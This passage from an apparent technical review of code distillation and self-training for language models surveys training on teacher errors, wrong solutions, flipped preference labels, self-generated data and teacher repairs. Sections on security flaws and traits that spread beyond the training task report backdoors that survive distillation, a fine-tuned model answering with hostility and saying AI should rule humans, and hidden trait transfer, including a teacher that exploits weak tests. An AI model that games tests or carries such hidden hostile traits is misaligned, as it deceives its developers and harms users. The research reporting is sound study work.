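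A much larger maths run suggests that the delay may not matter in full-scale training. It used about 57 times the training budget and started from a student that had never written some of its teacher's characteristic phrases in 1,024 samples. By the end, the student had closed 97% of the gap to the teacher for the median such phrase. The phrases were harmless, and many recombined words the student already used, so the run doesn't directly test whether bugs spread the same way. It is also unknown whether reverse KL delays rare skills as it does rare errors. If so, a developer who uses reverse KL to keep out errors may also keep out useful techniques.

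### What one answer conceals

The planted errors recur in the same form across many prompts, so training data can show how common they are. A teacher's uncertainty about a particular problem is harder to pass on. If a teacher solves a problem in 80% of attempts and the developer collects only one answer, the data will contain one correct or incorrect program and no indication of the teacher's success rate.

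Cui and Pei studied this loss by training DistilGPT2 students on answers that GPT-2 wrote to biomedical questions. With one sampled answer per question, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's, which makes a student look more certain than its teacher. In a second test, they gave 20 students identical training answers and found slightly more variation in the students than in the teacher, so it isn't settled whether students vary less or more than their teacher.

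Using five answers per question instead of one raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353, and the students' uncertainty followed the teacher's more closely. These models are tiny by current standards and the task wasn't programming, but it is easy to use more answers per question for code too. However, a fixed budget then covers fewer tasks. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, 64,000 tasks with one solution each gave better students than 16,000 tasks with four.

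### When wrong solutions don't hurt

Training on only wrong solutions often doesn't ruin a student, even though a student can copy a consistent error faithfully. SelfCodeAlign's base model, for example, improved by 12 points after training on answers that had failed its own tests.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write several solutions to each contest problem, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of those solutions.

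| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed every test | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The student trained only on wrong programs scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained only on correct programs. Taken at face value, this means wrong programs are better training data.

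The likelier explanation is that the two sets contain different mixes of problems. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 solves an easy problem in nine attempts out of ten and a hard one in one attempt out of ten. After ten attempts at each, the correct set holds nine solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem, while the failed set holds one attempt at the easy problem and nine at the hard one. Ahmad and colleagues checked the difficulty ratings and found that the failed solutions came from harder problems. Hard problems seem to make better training material, whether or not the teacher solves them. Wu and colleagues found that the most valuable tasks to train on were those where a teacher reasoned longest. The full set also had the advantage of being three times as large.

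A fair test needs right and wrong solutions to the same problems. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with MBPP, using four sets of 354 solutions each. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote a set of correct solutions and a set of wrong ones, which ran but failed at least one test. These two sets had 250 problems in common. The third set held human-written solutions, and the fourth held Gemma's paraphrases of them. The table gives the percentage of 200 test problems that each student solved at its best point in training.

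| Student | Human solutions | Human, paraphrased | Gemma's wrong solutions | Gemma's correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |

When the correct and wrong teacher solutions covered mostly the same problems, every student scored two to six points higher after training on the correct ones. This benefit is modest, between 4 and 12 test problems, but it is in the expected direction and fits Wu and colleagues' gain from checked solutions. Students trained on either set outperformed those trained on human solutions, and paraphrasing the human solutions was enough to close most of that gap. For these students, the form of a solution mattered at least as much as whether it worked.

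### Form and content

Experiments in maths show more clearly what student models learn from wrong solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 long solutions from a reasoning model, damaged them in different ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average score |
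|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by about three points, and even solutions full of false arithmetic helped. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, although each step stayed intact. The student was apparently learning how to work through a problem, including how to check its work and change approach, and it already knew enough arithmetic to ignore many of the errors. However, randomizing every digit left it unable to answer at all.

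*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between right and wrong answers with newer students. A Qwen3-4B model wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, and students trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved on the training problems themselves, from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. If it had memorized the wrong answers, its score on those problems should have collapsed.

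The students also improved at programming. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5.6% to 29.4% on LiveCodeBench after training on correct maths solutions, and to 28.0% after training on wrong ones. This can't show that buggy code is harmless, because the training data contained no programming solutions. The correct and wrong solutions also covered different mixtures of problems, as in OpenCodeReasoning.

Training on thoroughly flawed solutions can make a student worse than it was before training. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma for maths solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of a maths benchmark before any training. It solved 23% after training on correct solutions, 18% when a quarter of the set was flawed in this way, and 8% when all of it was. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach an exact target, wrong solutions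 helped the same student much less than correct ones, with scores of 16% and 36% respectively.

These results are compatible with those for the planted errors if the effect of mistakes depends on how consistent they are. Ordinary wrong solutions fail in thousands of different ways, and most of their steps are correct, so each mistake appears too rarely for the student to learn it. The planted error appeared at the same point in a fifth of the answers and was easy to learn. A developer should therefore worry less about the share of training programs that fail than about whether many fail in the same way, as they might if a teacher always fails to handle an empty list or calls a library function that no longer exists.

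### Wrong preference labels

A preference pair can be wrong in two ways. With weak tests, the chosen program may be faulty, but the rejected one is usually worse, so the preference is still roughly right. A mistaken test can reverse the labels. Suppose a model writing tests for `common` overlooks the word "sorted" and expects the shared elements in the order of the first list. The correct program then fails and an unsorted one passes.

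Training on a demonstration of the faulty `common` raises the probability of the whole program, most of which is right. If a flipped pair instead presents that program as the chosen answer and rejects a correct version with the same opening, the shared opening cancels out in DPO's loss. Training then pushes the model only toward the faulty last line and away from the correct one.

DPO also responds differently to the proportion of wrong labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrations contain the faulty version and the rest the correct one, the optimal student writes the faulty version with probability $\varepsilon$. If the labels are wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons between the two versions, and the reference model writes them equally often, the DPO derivation gives

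$$\frac{\pi(\text{correct})}{\pi(\text{faulty})}=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

| Share of wrong demonstrations or labels | Correct after demonstrations | Correct after DPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 2% |

DPO turns the majority verdict on a pair of programs into a near-certain preference. Occasional random flips do little harm at the optimum, and they even keep the student from widening the gap between the two programs indefinitely. A consistent mistake, such as a faulty test that gives the same wrong verdict every time, does more harm in preference labels than in demonstrations.

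Flipped pairs also gain influence as the student improves. DPO gives a pair more weight the more the student's implicit reward contradicts the pair's label. When the implicit reward is 2 higher for the correct program than for the incorrect one, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. None of the preference studies on code described earlier deliberately flipped labels, so it is uncertain how much this matters in a short training run.

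When people checked 150 of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the test outputs chosen by majority vote were right for 87.3% of them, so wrong labels are common enough to take seriously. Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the models share. The researchers reserved their best-checked tasks for reinforcement learning because they reasoned that wrong labels do more damage there than in demonstration training, but they didn't test this.

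Model judges can also fail to distinguish working programs from broken ones, as GPT-3.5 did in the CodeUltraFeedback experiments. Their labels are then nearly random with respect to correctness, and other features, such as long comments, determine which program in a pair is labeled better.

### Security flaws

The delay under reverse KL is unlikely to help with security flaws, because students already write them. In Saqib and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrote insecure programs almost as often as the untrained students did, so imitating its ordinary code would be unlikely to make a student much safer. Functional tests don't help either, since a program that builds a database query by pasting in a user's text can pass all of them.

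A backdoor is a deliberately planted flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the request. Li and colleagues' ErrOPD paper cites De Muri and colleagues (2025), who found that backdoors survived distillation if their triggers consisted of common tokens but not if the tokens were rare. This is consistent with distillation mainly transferring behaviour in situations that the training data cover.

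### Traits that spread beyond the training task

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can change its behavior outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions that way.

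The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure programs, but with requests that said the code was for a security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the code alone can't be the cause. One interpretation is that the student learns to act like the kind of assistant that would insert a vulnerability into someone's program without warning them, and then behaves that way in other tasks. Training on the insecure programs had a weaker effect on the open models they tried. For code distillation, this means that filtering insecure programs out of the training data protects the student's broader behavior as well as the security of its code.

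Subliminal learning is harder to filter out, because the training data show no visible sign of the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the preference and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or maths reasoning, and a hostile teacher could pass on its hostility in this way.

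"Subliminal Learning" shows that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, but the two must start from the same base model or from very similar weights. When the teacher and student were unrelated models, the effect largely disappeared. The paper also proves that if both start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The teacher's outputs carry traces of how its weights changed, and only a model with matching weights responds to those traces in the same way.

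Many code students don't meet this condition, because their teacher is larger or comes from another company. A student does meet it if its teacher is a copy of itself after reinforcement learning, as in several of the on-policy experiments. If that teacher has learned to exploit weak tests, the student may learn to do so too, even if every visible example is removed from the teacher's solutions. Li and colleagues' ErrOPD paper also cites a finding by Askin and colleagues (2026) that on-policy distillation with reverse KL transmits subliminal misalignment more strongly than training on demonstrations does. A possible reason is that such traits slightly affect many common tokens, which is where reverse KL acts most strongly.

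### A test in which censorship did not transfer

Even strong traits in the teacher don't always transfer to the student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids some political subjects. They asked each model paired questions about similar events, one sensitive in China and one not, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from American companies rated how heavily each answer was censored, from 0 to 100.

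On 76 pairs of political questions, the teacher's answers to the sensitive questions scored 45.45 points higher for censorship than its answers to the matched ones. The difference was −1.39 for the student and 0.43 for GPT-OSS-120B without this training. The student had improved at financial reasoning without picking up the teacher's censorship.

The result is consistent with the other experiments. The training data covered only finance, so the student saw few if any evasive political answers, and the teacher and student have different origins, which makes subliminal transfer unlikely. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers to general questions might well behave differently. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells models and has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of distillation is safe, but they published their questions, code and models, so others can repeat the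 test.

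## Experiments with self-generated data and no teacher

A student trained without a teacher avoids the teacher's errors and hidden traits but also misses its knowledge. SelfCodeAlign showed that a base model can improve by training on its own tested answers. Most later studies start with models that already follow instructions and so have less to gain from learning the right format, and some also don't test the answers.

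### Training on unchecked answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had six models each answer about 10,000 programming contest problems once. They threw out empty answers and one-line stubs but ran no tests. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers with ordinary demonstration training. The only special step was to shift the temperature and exclude unlikely tokens during sampling.

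The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench v6, with problems from February to May 2025. The "Thinking" models and GPT-OSS-20B are reasoning models.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
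| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

All six models improved. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved more problems in one attempt than it had previously solved in five, and its pass@1 on hard problems rose from 18.3% to 33.6%.

Better sampling settings alone don't seem to explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. But the size of the gain depends on the settings used in training. In a separate search over temperatures and cutoffs with the same model, the best run reached 49.7%.

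### Positions that need precision and positions that need variety

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by a conflict between two kinds of position in a program. The function below sorts a list by splitting it in half, and assumes that `merge` is defined elsewhere:

```python
def sort_list(a):
    if len(a) < 2:
        return a
    mid = len(a) // 2
    return merge(sort_list(a[:mid]), sort_list(a[mid:]))
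```

The paper calls the first `mid` a fork because several tokens are reasonable there. For example, the model could have written `pivot` and gone on to a different sorting algorithm. The later uses of `mid` are locks, where only one token is right but many wrong ones still have a little probability. A high temperature helps the model try different algorithms at forks, but it also causes wrong tokens at locks.

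Suppose a problem has one fork and 20 locks. At the fork, the model gives three algorithms probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second is fast enough to pass. At each lock, the right token has probability 0.99 and ten wrong tokens have 0.001 each. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1.

| Temperature | Right algorithm | All 20 locks right | Program correct |
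|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | nearly 100% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 82% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 15% | 3% |

Suppose the developer samples training answers at temperature 1.5 but keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability. This leaves only the right token at each lock and all three algorithms at the fork. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would write a correct program 22% of the time.

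The original model would do equally well with the same temperature and cutoff, so training has not helped yet. It helps when the developer samples from the student at temperature 1.5 again. The student has no wrong tokens left at the locks, and its chance of success rises to 27%. The original model would need a temperature of 2.25 to produce the same variety at the fork. At that temperature, wrong tokens would return at the locks, and the model would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, even with the cutoff.

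Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Training concentrated more probability on the model's top few tokens, and raising the temperature then spread its choices among those tokens more than it had before training. They mainly varied the temperature when testing the original model, though, so searching over temperatures and cutoffs together might narrow the gap.

Another experiment used very bad training data. At a training temperature of 2.0 with no cutoff, about 62% of the answers contained no extractable code, and many others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still scored 48.1%, nearly six points above its starting score.

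Correct programs can't have been the main source of that gain. The model generated all of its training data except the problem statements, so training most likely brought out ability it already had. The rise in pass@5 is consistent with this, because the original model might have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts.

### Checking without running the code

Training a model on its own unchecked answers doesn't always help. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to coding questions, and its scores fell on two versions of LiveCodeBench. When the model checked the answers before training, its scores rose.

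The model checked its own answers without using tests. It wrote eight answers to each of 9,168 coding questions and judged each answer in three ways. It guessed the question from the answer and compared the guess with the real question, looked for errors of fact or logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times, and an answer entered the training set only if it passed every time.

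| Model | LiveCodeBench v5 before | After | LiveCodeBench v6 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 49.0 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

Lee and Liang's headline coding gain of 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B is the sum of its gains on the two versions, which average about four points. In maths, the three-part check raised scores by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a plain question about correctness. A very strict check can leave too little data if the model writes only one answer per question.

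The two studies may disagree about unchecked answers because they sampled them differently. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model cannot improve by imitating its own output exactly. Zhang and colleagues reshaped the probabilities before training, which gave the model a way to improve. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8 with a mild cutoff, so their unfiltered data gave the model little to learn except its own mistakes. The studies also used different models and problems, and nobody has yet compared the two sampling methods with everything else the same.

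### A strict test and a lenient one

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable a check on self-generated training data has to be. They asked Qwen3-14B to write complete video games for the Godot game engine from one-paragraph descriptions. They first trained the model on 111 reference projects, then had it write eight games for each training description. They combined the games that passed a check with the reference projects and retrained from the base model. The final tests used 25 descriptions from four types of game that the model had never trained on.

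The strict check required a game to launch without errors. The lenient check only opened the project and closed it, which Godot can do even if a script is unreadable. The lenient check accepted 887 of the model's first 888 games, but only 73 of them passed the strict one.

| Training | Games that launch cleanly |
|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% |
| Plus extra copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
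| Plus 67 games that passed the lenient check | 8.6% |
| Plus 67 games that passed the strict check | 13.6% |
| Second round, strict check | 30.9% |
| Third round, strict check | 42.2% |

With the lenient check, 54 of the 67 added games were broken, and the model did not improve. A game that launches cleanly may still be bad. A separate judge, never used in training, counted the games that launched and matched their description, and these rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred over the three rounds.

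Zhou and colleagues then measured the effect of precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own answers to programming problems, after replacing some of the correct answers with wrong ones to the same problems.

| Share of training programs that pass all tests | Gain in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
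| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. A dataset in which half the programs are correct produces about half the gain of a fully correct one, and the wrong programs mostly contribute nothing.

Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct answers to each problem but kept the training set the same size, the score changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered the score by 1.6 points. A developer filtering demonstrations should therefore prefer a strict check, provided enough programs pass it for each problem. Generating more programs does not make up for a loose check. Increasing the attempts per problem from eight to 32 added 1.6 points with strict tests, but gave no clear gain when programs had to pass only half of the tests.

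Wrongly rejecting correct programs does more harm in reinforcement learning than in filtering. A filter only leaves such a program out, but a reward of zero trains the model away from it. When a quarter of correct attempts were counted as failures, 61% of the model's training attempts succeeded, compared with 70% under accurate rewards. The effect on new problems was too uncertain to measure.

### Tests written by the same model

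Those experiments had a game engine or existing tests to rely on. Now suppose a model has to write its own tests, and gives three answers to the `common` task, each with its own program and test:

| Program | Test 1: [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] give [2, 3] | Test 2: [6, 8, 1] twice gives [1, 6, 8] | Test 3: [6, 8, 1] twice gives [6, 8, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B: loses the sorted order | Pass | Fail | Fail |
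| C: keeps the order of the first list | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Program C and test 3 come from the same answer and contain the same mistake. If the developer runs each program only against its own test, C passes and enters the training data.

*DSTC* (2024) describes a way to limit this. It runs every program against every test and chooses a preference pair in four steps:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests, here A.
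2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, here test 2.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails, here test 1.
4. The rejected program is the worst of those that fail it, here C.

The faulty test does not affect the result. Each answer in the pair is then a program followed by a statement that it should satisfy its test. The preference is therefore valid in at least a narrow sense, because the chosen program satisfies the test printed below it and the rejected one doesn't.

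For StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, the method raised the share of chosen programs that were actually correct from 45.1% to 51.9% and lowered the share of rejected programs that were correct from 23.1% to 16.7%. The chosen program was correct and the rejected one wrong in 36.9% of pairs, up from 26.2%. The reverse was true in 1.7% of pairs, down from 4.2%. It follows that both programs were still wrong in about 46% of pairs.

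DPO on the improved pairs raised the model's HumanEval+ score from 62.2% to 66.5%, while DPO on ordinary self-generated pairs left it at 62.2%. On MBPP+, the ordinary pairs gave a slightly higher score (62.2% versus 61.9%). Voting would still miss a mistake that most of the answers share.

### Do the gains accumulate?

In the game experiment, each round helped more than one would expect from a larger training set alone, because better models wrote better training data. When Zhou and colleagues took the same number of games from the model's second generation instead of its first, the next model's launch rate was 22.4% rather than 13.6%.

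Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a different pattern, with smaller gains in the second round of training than in the first. The task was to infer a short text-editing program from two examples of its input and output, and an exact interpreter checked every answer on further examples. A Qwen3-4B model trained for two rounds on its own correct programs. Over four runs, pass@8 on easier tasks rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and then 2.8 points.

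With more attempts, the starting model overtook the trained one:

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

In all four runs, the trained model found its usual solutions more reliably but solved fewer problems overall. Strozzi calls this amplification, as opposed to compounding, in which the model would eventually solve problems that the starting model could not.

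The game model's coverage, the share of descriptions for which at least one of 32 games launched, rose from 84% to 100%. Launching is an easier target because any working game counts. Once coverage reaches 100%, a later loss may not be visible. The training data also differed, since Zhou and colleagues kept the reference projects in every round, whereas Strozzi trained each model only on the programs from that round. Strozzi's study covers only two rounds with one model, so it can't rule out slower gains over many rounds.

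### The pass@k dispute

Reinforcement learning from test results also trains a model on its own attempts, and researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one maths run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

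The pattern was similar for code, in tests that included a Qwen2.5-7B model and DeepCoder-14B. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models could solve almost no problems that the originals couldn't. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore variety in its outputs didn't close the gap. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

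One objection is that, given enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The objection matters little for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

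Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reply for code in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small language for programming machines that sort robots, so no model could have seen it in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because no attempt passed and so the model never received a reward.

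The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed. After about 100 steps, the rate of full solutions had risen only slightly, to under 1%, but that was enough for them to switch to the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

This is good evidence that training can go beyond what a model would find by sampling at any practical scale. The original model had no success in 12,800 attempts on 100 test problems, so its success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the outcome can be "sharpening or discovery", depending on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the task. In separate tests on simulations of bouncing balls, their trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combined skills, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind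 of solution.

The dispute has continued into 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for gains beyond the base model, and Strozzi warns that an observed success rate of zero can be misleading. Some categories of text-editing task that the model never solved in three to five trials had true success rates between 5% and 38%. The positions are compatible if the result depends on whether the reward gives partial credit. A pass-or-fail reward strengthens solutions the model already produces, while partial credit can lead it to new ones. The partial credit comes from the tests, so the model isn't improving from its own outputs alone.

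### When repeated training narrows the outputs

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* gives a simple account of how diversity disappears. If a model generates $N$ samples and is then replaced by one that reproduces their distribution exactly, the expected diversity falls by a fraction $1/N$, because the samples miss some rare outputs. With 100 samples per round, about 39% of the diversity is gone after 50 rounds. Keeping earlier data or adding fresh data can prevent this.

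Pass@5 rose in Apple's experiment, which used one sample per problem, although the formula, taken literally, implies that this would remove all variety after a single round. The model learned from 10,000 problems at once instead of memorizing each answer, so the formula illustrates the risk of repeated replacement but does not predict what will happen to a real student.

Sampling temperature also matters. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own English text for nine rounds. Every measure of variety fell at temperatures below about 0.93 and rose at temperatures above about 1.04. Between those temperatures, the vocabulary shrank while the most common words became less dominant. At a temperature of 1, texts of equal length contained 43% fewer different words by the end. A developer who tracks only one measure could therefore miss the loss. More variety also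 didn't reliably mean better text.

When a model trains repeatedly on its own text, reusing the same random seed can make it lose variety faster. *Break Step* (2026) studies such loops in models of one to four billion parameters, with the same seed in every round. Some models lost variety much faster than others. Srivastava cites an experiment by Liu and Han in which changing the seeds removed the rapid loss, so developers should use a new seed for each round.

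Problems can become repetitive if the model also writes them. In the maths experiments in *R-Diverse* (2026), a self-training method called R-Zero brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average score of 49.1 after three rounds, but the score fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that penalized repeated problems and repeated skills kept improving and reached 52.6.

### Knowledge the model lacks

A model's own outputs can replace a teacher's for several purposes that don't require new knowledge. Training on them can teach a base model the format of a good answer and help it more reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally. With a precise check, the model's outputs can also be filtered to provide a set of correct programs.

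The gains can be large even on tests of knowledge. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 E2B only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra", and had it write questions and answers. It kept a question only if it could reproduce the answer, both from scratch and after rewording the question, and if the current student sometimes got it wrong. A slowly updated copy of the model, which could see the answer, then scored the student's tokens. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, rose by 10.2 points. No outside facts entered the training, so Sick and colleagues attribute the gain to abilities the model already had.

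Selecting among a model's programs can't help if none of them is correct. In Strozzi's experiment, the starting model made 64 attempts at each task. It produced a program that fitted the visible examples for 79% of the easier tasks, but a correct program for only 68%. In the 11% that made up the difference, some programs fitted the examples but none was correct.

Missing facts are a harder limit. Suppose a software library renames a function after a model's training ends. The model may write the old name in a thousand attempts, and all of them would fail the tests, leaving no correct program to train on. A person, the library's documentation or a newer teacher could supply the new name, and an error message might supply part of it. Yue and colleagues' results in maths fit this distinction between learning from a model's own attempts and learning from an outside source. A 7-billion-parameter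 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested, which their reinforcement-trained models did not.

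## Experiments with corrected code

When a teacher model repairs a student model's failed programs, the repairs can add knowledge the student lacks while staying close to the student's own code. Solutions the teacher writes from scratch are often very different from what the student would write.

### One attempt and three training records

The faulty version of `common` ends with `return list(set(shared))` and returns [8, 1, 6], but the test expects [1, 6, 8]. The repair changes the last line to `return shared`. A developer can train a model on this record in three ways.

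| Use of the record | What the student sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Repair as a demonstration | The request | The repaired program |
| Preference pair | The request | The repaired program (chosen) rather than its own attempt (rejected) |
| Repair as a skill | The request, its failed attempt and the test message | The repaired program |

When the student is trained on the repair as a demonstration, most of the training signal comes from the last line, because the student already assigns high probability to the rest. A fresh solution such as `return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))` is just as correct, but it would also teach the student to write the function in one line, which is unrelated to the bug.

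The two programs in the preference pair differ only in the last line, so DPO acts only on that line. In the security experiments, however, DPO on similar pairs added almost nothing to demonstration training, so this precision doesn't guarantee a good result.

Training the student to repair code prepares it to fix a program after a test fails. In deployment, it can use this skill only if a test is available and it gets a second attempt.

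### Teacher corrections compared with fresh solutions

*Personalised Distillation* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a teacher's corrections are better training data than its own solutions. ChatGPT wrote about 10,000 Python tasks, with a solution and five tests for each. Each student attempted every task once, and ChatGPT tried to repair the failures while staying as close as possible to the student's code. The researchers kept the repairs that passed the tests. CodeGen-mono-6B, one of the students, failed about 6,500 tasks, and ChatGPT repaired half of them. Collecting the repairs cost between four and seven dollars per student.

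The table compares these repairs with ChatGPT's fresh solutions, both for all the tasks and for exactly the tasks with a successful repair.

| Student | Training data | Examples | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@20 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | Fresh solutions, all tasks | 10,000 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
| CodeGen-6B | Fresh solutions, repaired tasks only | 3,300 | 31.7 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
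| CodeGen-6B | Repairs | 3,300 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| CodeGen-16B | Fresh solutions, all tasks | 10,000 | 34.0 | 63.8 | 48.9 |
| CodeGen-16B | Fresh solutions, repaired tasks only | 2,800 | 36.7 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| CodeGen-16B | Repairs | 2,800 | 37.7 | 70.0 | 47.7 |

On the same tasks, training on repairs works better than training on fresh solutions in every column. The advantage in HumanEval pass@1 is only about five problems for the smaller student and two for the larger one. It is larger at 20 attempts, especially for the 16-billion-parameter model. This may be because repairs preserve the student's varied approaches, while fresh solutions teach it ChatGPT's usual one.

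After training on repair as a skill, the 6-billion-parameter student solved 32.4% of HumanEval and 48.2% of MBPP on its first attempt. It did worse on HumanEval but better on MBPP than when it was trained on repairs as demonstrations. A second attempt, after the student had seen the results of the example tests in the request, raised the scores to 33.4% and 52.7%. When the researchers used ChatGPT's fresh solutions as the target for the same repair exercises, a second attempt did not improve the HumanEval score, which suggests that the student had learned to replace its program rather than fix it.

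Corrections also seem to work better for the model that made the mistakes. When CodeGen-16B trained on a mixture of repairs and fresh solutions chosen for its own failures, it solved 36.4% of HumanEval and 51.4% of MBPP. With the mixture made for the 6-billion-parameter model, it solved 33.0% and 43.2%, no better than with ordinary fresh solutions.

A second round of corrections helped less. ChatGPT could repair only 35% of the improved student's remaining failures, and the student's first-attempt score rose by 2.3 points on MBPP but fell by 1.1 on HumanEval.

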